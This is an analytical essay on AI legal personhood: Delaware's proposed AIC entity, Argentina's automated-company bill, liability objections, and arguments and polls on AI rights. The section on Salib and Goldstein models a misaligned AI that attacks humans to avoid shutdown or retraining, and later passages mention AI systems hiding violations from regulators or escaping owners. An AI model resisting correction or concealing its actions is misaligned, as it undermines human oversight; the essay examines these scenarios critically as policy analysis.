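*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the plan in Fortune on 14 July 2026. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI agents for legal and compliance work. Stan objects that the two people who publicly authored the plan are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it.

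The text strengthens this objection. The Secretary of State would chair the committee that admits companies, appoint two of its members, administer the trial (or choose who does) and set the minimum capital. The Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would also sit on the committee, which offers some protection. But applicants could not appeal its decisions to a court under the state's administrative procedure law, and the public could not use freedom-of-information requests to see what companies submitted. Supporters told Spotlight Delaware that the trial would let the state test how autonomous businesses operate, but outsiders would find it hard to check the results.

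Experts with a commercial interest often help to write company law, and their involvement does not make the bill a bad one. It does give opponents an easy argument, which matters because the bill needs the votes of three-fifths of each chamber.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a much broader bill on 29 May 2026 that would overhaul the companies law in force since 1972. Companies could do business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms without any employees, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a separate form of company for DAOs.

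Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before senators on 24 June, telling them there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the government's senators revived the committee debate on 11 August.

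Later that month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced concessions. An automated company would need a responsible person, either a human being or a company, and at least one of its administrators would have to be able to control the automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that this rules out a company with no human participation. On 20 August the bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee, with more hearings to come.

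Milei has said that human shareholders would be optional, which is true only in a limited sense. The bill's clause on automation removes the need for employees, not shareholders. The bill does allow any type of company to have a single shareholder, and it lets one such company own another, so the direct owner need not be human, as is already normal for a subsidiary. But the company still has a shareholder, and a person is usually the ultimate owner. Existing Argentine law, El Cronista explains, does not provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or companies that human beings represent.

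Some Argentine jurists, by contrast, maintain that the AI gains no legal personality. They are right, because a company that uses AI is itself the legal person, whoever or whatever administers it. But one of their own reasons, that a DAO has human administrators, covers only part of the bill. Article 260 does require human beings on a DAO's administering body. The company's assets pay for harm that its software causes, and an administrator is personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power or breaking the law. These articles concern only DAOs, however. If the original bill had clearly required the same of automated companies, Bullrich would probably not have needed to promise a responsible person in August.

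A bill in Argentina's lower house, separate from the government's, would also cover automated companies. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would give such a company full legal personality and limited liability, but would require a human living in Argentina to answer for it. If that post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the administrators and shareholders who had allowed the vacancy would become personally liable for debts arising during it.

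### Zucca's objection about split and shared risks

Both proposals assume that the law can treat an AI-run company much like any other company with limited liability. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, disputed this in a paper. Solum (2026) published the abstract on 9 November, in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, and highly recommended the paper.

Zucca first argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. For example, an owner with $1 million might have ten AI systems, each of which could do $1 million of damage. If one company runs all ten, the first victim can collect the full $1 million, but if ten companies hold $100,000 each, the same victim gets only $100,000. A minimum capital rule for each company does little to stop this unless the minimum is high.

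Second, many of these entities will run on the same model. Insurance works because accidents mostly happen separately, but a defect in a shared model can make every system that uses it fail in the same week. The developer is best placed to prevent that, yet under current rules it bears only a small part of the cost. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells the risk to others. Rules for such sales require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk, but Zucca calculates that a developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model cannot pay.

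Ordinary capital rules would not solve the problem either. Insurers commonly have to hold enough capital to survive all but one in 200 possible years. A shared failure expected once in 500 years falls outside that standard, so a firm would gain almost nothing by making it much less likely. Zucca would instead add up liability across companies under common control, make developers pay for defects in their models and require them to hold capital against that liability.

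Delaware's draft partly answers the first point. Every test needs its own application, fee and approval, and every AIC pays $1,000 a year in tax, so nobody could quickly create thousands of them. If courts read the duty to top up capital literally, the owner might also have to use its own money. But the owner can be an LLC with few assets beyond what the committee demands, and no clause in the draft combines liability across companies. In Argentina, Bullrich's change would give victims somebody to sue, though a responsible company could have as few assets as the one it is responsible for. The lower-house bill goes further by requiring insurance for larger or riskier automated companies and providing that belonging to a group does not reduce responsibility.

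Neither Delaware's draft nor the lower-house bill makes model developers liable for defects that affect many companies at once. Legislators could add such a rule without creating a new legal person, so Zucca's argument is a reason to expect stricter bills, which may take longer to pass. The argument is stronger against granting personhood directly to an AI system, because there might be no owner to top up its capital.

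### How a forecast would resolve if the bills passed

| Reading | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill as sent in May |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic grant | No | No |
| AI-run company | Yes, once an AIC starts business | Yes, once an automated company lets an AI system make its decisions |
| Direct grant | No, but one definition invites dispute | No |

Under the Delaware bill, the company would hold the rights. An AIC could sue and be sued in its own name and would be a separate entity from its member, but the AI agent could not own anything. If an AIC bought a warehouse, the company would own it, and any assets remaining after the company closed would go to the member.

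The Delaware General Assembly draft defines "person" to include an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". It also binds the agent to the operating agreement and requires it to keep signed records of its actions. A direct grant of legal personhood needs only one right or duty, so someone could argue that these duties are enough.

The argument should fail. Only the company and the member can enforce the operating agreement, and the agent has no assets from which to pay damages. If the agent breaks the rules, the member can replace it, a court can dissolve the company, and the company or the member pays any damages. The definition of "person" applies only within the chapter on AICs, and seems intended to let ordinary company law make sense when the manager is software. A strict question should therefore resolve no. A question that asks only whether a statute defines an AI as a "person"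 would resolve yes, so its author should exclude definitions that apply to only one chapter of a code.

The scheme could start up to six months after enactment. If Delaware enacted it in mid-2027, it would expire in mid-2030 unless extended. A question about whether any jurisdiction creates AI-run companies by the end of 2035 could then resolve yes, even though a question about whether any jurisdiction still has them on that date could resolve no.

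Argentina's bill gives even less support to a direct grant of personhood to an AI system, because the automated company, not the AI, would own the property and owe the debts. The August change might also stop the company from counting as AI-run, depending on how that term is defined. An AI system could still make the daily decisions under a responsible person's supervision, which would meet the definition used here but not one that excludes all human involvement.

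That definition also has a weakness, because any owner can already let an AI system make a company's decisions. Andon Market is nearly an example. A loosely worded question about AI-run companies may therefore resolve yes before either legislature votes. A useful question should require a law that expressly allows an AI system to manage a company, and at least one company formed under that law.

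## Arguments and public opinion that could move lawmakers

The Delaware and Argentine bills would let AI systems run businesses without becoming persons, so lawmakers would need another reason to grant personhood directly. Advocates argue that people harmed by AI need somebody to sue, that rights would make powerful AI systems less likely to turn on humans, and that some systems may come to deserve rights for their own sake. These arguments have persuaded some academics but no legislature, and most US voters reject legal personhood for AI.

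### Somebody to sue

The European Parliament considered electronic personhood so that victims could recover damages when no human was clearly at fault. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that scholars and law reform bodies have suggested something similar for driverless cars. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality for AI as an option for debate in a 2025 discussion paper but did not propose it.

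Novelli, Floridi and Sartor explain in *AI as Legal Persons* that limited personhood could take several forms. An AI system treated like a child would be protected against harm but could not make contracts or go to court by itself, while one treated like a company could do both but would have few protections. Only the company model would do much for people harmed by an AI system, because a defendant needs money to compensate them.

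In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued, as critics of the European proposal also did, that electronic persons would shield their makers from liability. They added that nobody could hold such a person to account. A fine deters a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, observes that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system would deter it.

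An AI person would need enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million injury. If its operator is liable, the operator faces an average cost of $20,000 a year and has a good reason to spend money on safety. If the robot is the only defendant and owns $100,000, the operator would lose only $1,000 a year on average, and an injured person would recover 5% of the loss. To fix this, the law would have to make the robot hold $2 million or carry that much insurance, at a premium that rises with the risk. It would also have to stop the owner from emptying the robot's account before a claim.

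Such rules could work, but requiring the operator to buy the insurance would also work, and it wouldn't create a new legal person. Chesterman prefers this approach, along with traceable code and strict oversight duties. Even a separate fund doesn't require personhood. In Roman law, an enslaved person could trade with a fund called the *peculium* while legally remaining property.

An AI system with no operator is the hard case because it has nobody to insure it. But a system that has escaped its owner is unlikely to register with the state and deposit capital unless it gets something in return.

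AI companies have made lawmakers more suspicious of anything that sounds like AI rights. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI, a chatbot company, responded when the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued it over his suicide. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Winning on free speech would not have given the chatbot legal personhood, because the right would have belonged to the company or its users. But such defences lend support to the warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) that personhood would insulate AI companies from liability, which lawmakers of both parties can use as an argument against it.

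### Trade instead of conflict

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give AI systems rights in order to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they consider an AI system that is misaligned (it pursues goals humans don't want), plans strategically and is roughly as capable as a human. Under current law its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the police and courts will back the owner. The system already expects to lose everything, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it.

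They model this as a game. For humans, "attack" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

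If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be deleted a fragile solution. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but the right would ensure that it kept some of the value. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they got more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but if it is worth 3,999, no version of the right can keep the peace. Humans would also be tempted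 to withdraw a right that cost them money.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Courts can enforce that contract, whereas a contract not to start a war would be worthless because there might be no court left after the war to enforce it. In the model, each trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. This raises the bottom right cell of the table above 5,000 for both sides and leaves the other cells unchanged.

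This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI expects humans to attack, attacking still gives it 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this, which is partly why they want lawmakers to act early. Granting rights to AI systems that humans could easily exploit would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions, because humans would be giving up an advantage.

#### Would the AI respond to these incentives?

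The argument works only if the AI cares enough about the future, though the AI does not have to be conscious. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is wrong if the discount is steep enough. Suppose the AI sees a 1 in 1,000 chance, before each new trade, that humans will end the arrangement and leave it with nothing more. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is then worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, while a successful attack is still worth 5,000, so adding more trades cannot close the gap. Trades worth 6 each would reverse the result, so the conclusion depends on quantities that nobody can measure yet.

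Rights could help by making the AI more confident that trade will continue. But it would still have reason to doubt this, because AI developers replace their models often and legislatures can repeal statutes.

#### Would the AI stay too weak to win?

Salib and Goldstein say that rights matter only for AI systems of "moderate power". Humans can control weaker systems anyway, and much stronger ones could defeat humans with few losses and would have no need to trade. They illustrate the middle case with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so each prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than that. If the AI were instead 95% likely to win and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, the AI would expect to get about 90% by fighting, and humans could avoid war only by giving up nearly everything.

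The danger is that a moderately powerful AI system could use its income to become much more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI system would be barred from improving itself without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and it might have to record how it used its computing power. These duties will help only if regulators can detect violations, which a system may be able to hide from them.

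Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and that legal rights would speed the loss of human control. Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, put it more bluntly in the title of the institute's 2 December podcast episode, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. Legal rights could have this effect because an AI system with money can pay for more computing power and human help, and one that can sue can challenge safety rules in court. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites several philosophers who worry that political rights could also hinder safety work by forbidding intrusive monitoring or deceptive tests.

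Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it. This follows only if their first table correctly describes the default situation. If humans can still contain a system, giving it property makes it harder to contain and gains humans little. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) defends the middle position that due process and the balancing of rights make AI rights compatible with safety.

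Hoel and Aguirre's case is easier to make to a legislature. A lawmaker who believes that an AI system might attack humanity will find it more natural to vote to shut it down than to let it have a bank account. Even Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on building such systems might be wise if it were feasible. Their argument would be more persuasive if bans had visibly failed and some AI systems were already keeping agreements with people.

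### Rights for the AI's own sake

AI welfare researchers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. With other colleagues, they have urged AI companies to start preparing for that possibility now. A company that profits from a system may not protect it voluntarily, which is a reason to protect it by law. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Does AI Have Rights?* that if an AI system can experience emotions such as distress and joy, it has moral rights and should have legal rights too.

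Lawmakers may have to decide whether to grant AI systems rights without knowing whether the systems deserve them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two possible mistakes in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). If people deny rights to a system that deserves them, they may delete a person to save $10 a month. If they grant full rights to a system that feels nothing, they may sacrifice real human interests for it. In *Humanlike*, a book under contract, Schwitzgebel expects AI systems that might deserve humanlike rights, "but only might", within five to thirty years.

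A legislature could try to prevent AI suffering without creating a legal person, just as animal welfare laws protect dogs without making them persons. It could forbid companies to train AI systems in ways that might cause distress. Novelli and colleagues describe a minimal theory on which a single right is enough for personhood, so protected animals would already be legal persons, but they add that hardly anyone treats animals as legal persons in practice. An anti-cruelty law for AI would be a direct grant of personhood only if it gave the system an enforceable right of its own, for example through a guardian who could sue in its name.

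Some legal scholars think protection will not be enough. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, ask what courts will do when people want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, none of which the law allows with an object. They think some advanced future systems may fit better in law as persons than as objects. The moral argument is for something like the status of a natural person, with protections such as a right to life, which is much more to grant than the right to hold a bank account.

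Interviews with 29 experts on the governance of digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) between February and April 2026 found that almost all opposed legislating now and only one supported it. They generally agreed that today's AI systems should not have rights. A law passed early could be hard to reverse, and several feared that loud public advocacy would backfire. But all 27 who discussed the US exclusion bills also had concerns about those. The people who take AI welfare most seriously are therefore not lobbying for a direct grant of personhood, which removes the most likely source of an organised campaign in the next few years.

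The best expert forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It covered only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly equal to a human's. The median probability that such a system would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably included too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

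Respondents also forecast the ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that it was an AI system created by 2040. Most expected many digital minds to claim that they were conscious or that they deserved legal protection or civil rights. Respondents expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm but limited support for full civil rights, and disagreed about whether the subject would become a major political issue.

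So a 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040 does not imply a 40% chance of legal personhood by then. Even if a digital mind existed, people would have to believe it was one, and lawmakers would have to grant it personhood rather than just protect it. If it were created in 2039, lawmakers would have almost no time to act.

A sympathetic case might move judges before it moved legislators. Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, has asked whether a court could really tell a system that seemed to think and to be unhappy that it was mere property. A New York court refused to treat chimpanzees as persons on the grounds that they could not bear legal duties. An AI system with assets might meet that objection better than a chimpanzee could, and Ehrett thinks a case for AI rights would have far more money behind it. But Novelli and colleagues conclude that courts are unlikely to act alone. They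 cite a study of US rulings on artificial entities in which the most common condition for personhood, at 45%, was a basis in statute.

### What the polls show

Surveys put the question in very different ways, and the wording makes a large difference.

In November 2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* reported the views of the public and of AI practitioners on whether AI models will ever need protections like human rights. The Future of Life Institute cites a poll of US voters by Noble Predictive Insights for the news site The Center Square. In two older surveys, the Sentience Institute, a research group that favours AI rights, and the legal researchers Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter each asked US adults to imagine a sentient AI (one that can have feelings).

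| Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 (published) | AI practitioners | Will AI models ever require protections like human rights? | 42% strongly rejected this, 17% rejected it less strongly, 21% were neutral |
| June 2026 | US registered voters | Should AI always be a tool under human control, or should advanced AI eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood? | 77% always a tool, 11% eventually eligible |
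| 2023 | US adults | Should sentient AI have legal rights? | 38% in favour |
| 2021 (published) | 1,061 US adults | Should sentient AI have legal personhood? | About a third in favour in at least some cases |

The 38% and 11% figures come from different questions, so the drop doesn't show that support collapsed. Respondents in 2023 were told to assume the AI was sentient, which most opponents doubt. The 2026 question presented human control as the alternative to rights, which made rights sound like a loss of control. The Sentience Institute found that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but these two polls can't show whether support for personhood has changed since.

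Surveys provide limited evidence about public attitudes to cruelty toward AI. Martínez and Winter found that people wanted less legal protection for sentient AI than for animals or the environment, so sympathy for protection is not overwhelming. The expectation that the public will accept protection from harm well before civil rights comes mainly from the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey. It is plausible, since a ban on cruelty requires no sacrifice from most voters and gives the AI no power over them.

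People's attachment to particular chatbots could change public opinion faster than philosophical arguments do. In early 2026 some users campaigned to save GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI was retiring, and called its replacement cruel. More than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to the Future of Life Institute. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) expects a substantial push for personhood soon from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves.

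Opponents of AI personhood are much better organised than its supporters. They include state legislators, AI safety campaigners and religious leaders, among them Pope Leo XIV, who has written that AI systems do not bear responsibility for consequences. On the other side, the United Foundation for AI Rights compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. As long as most voters think of AI as a tool, that comparison will probably offend more of them than it persuades.
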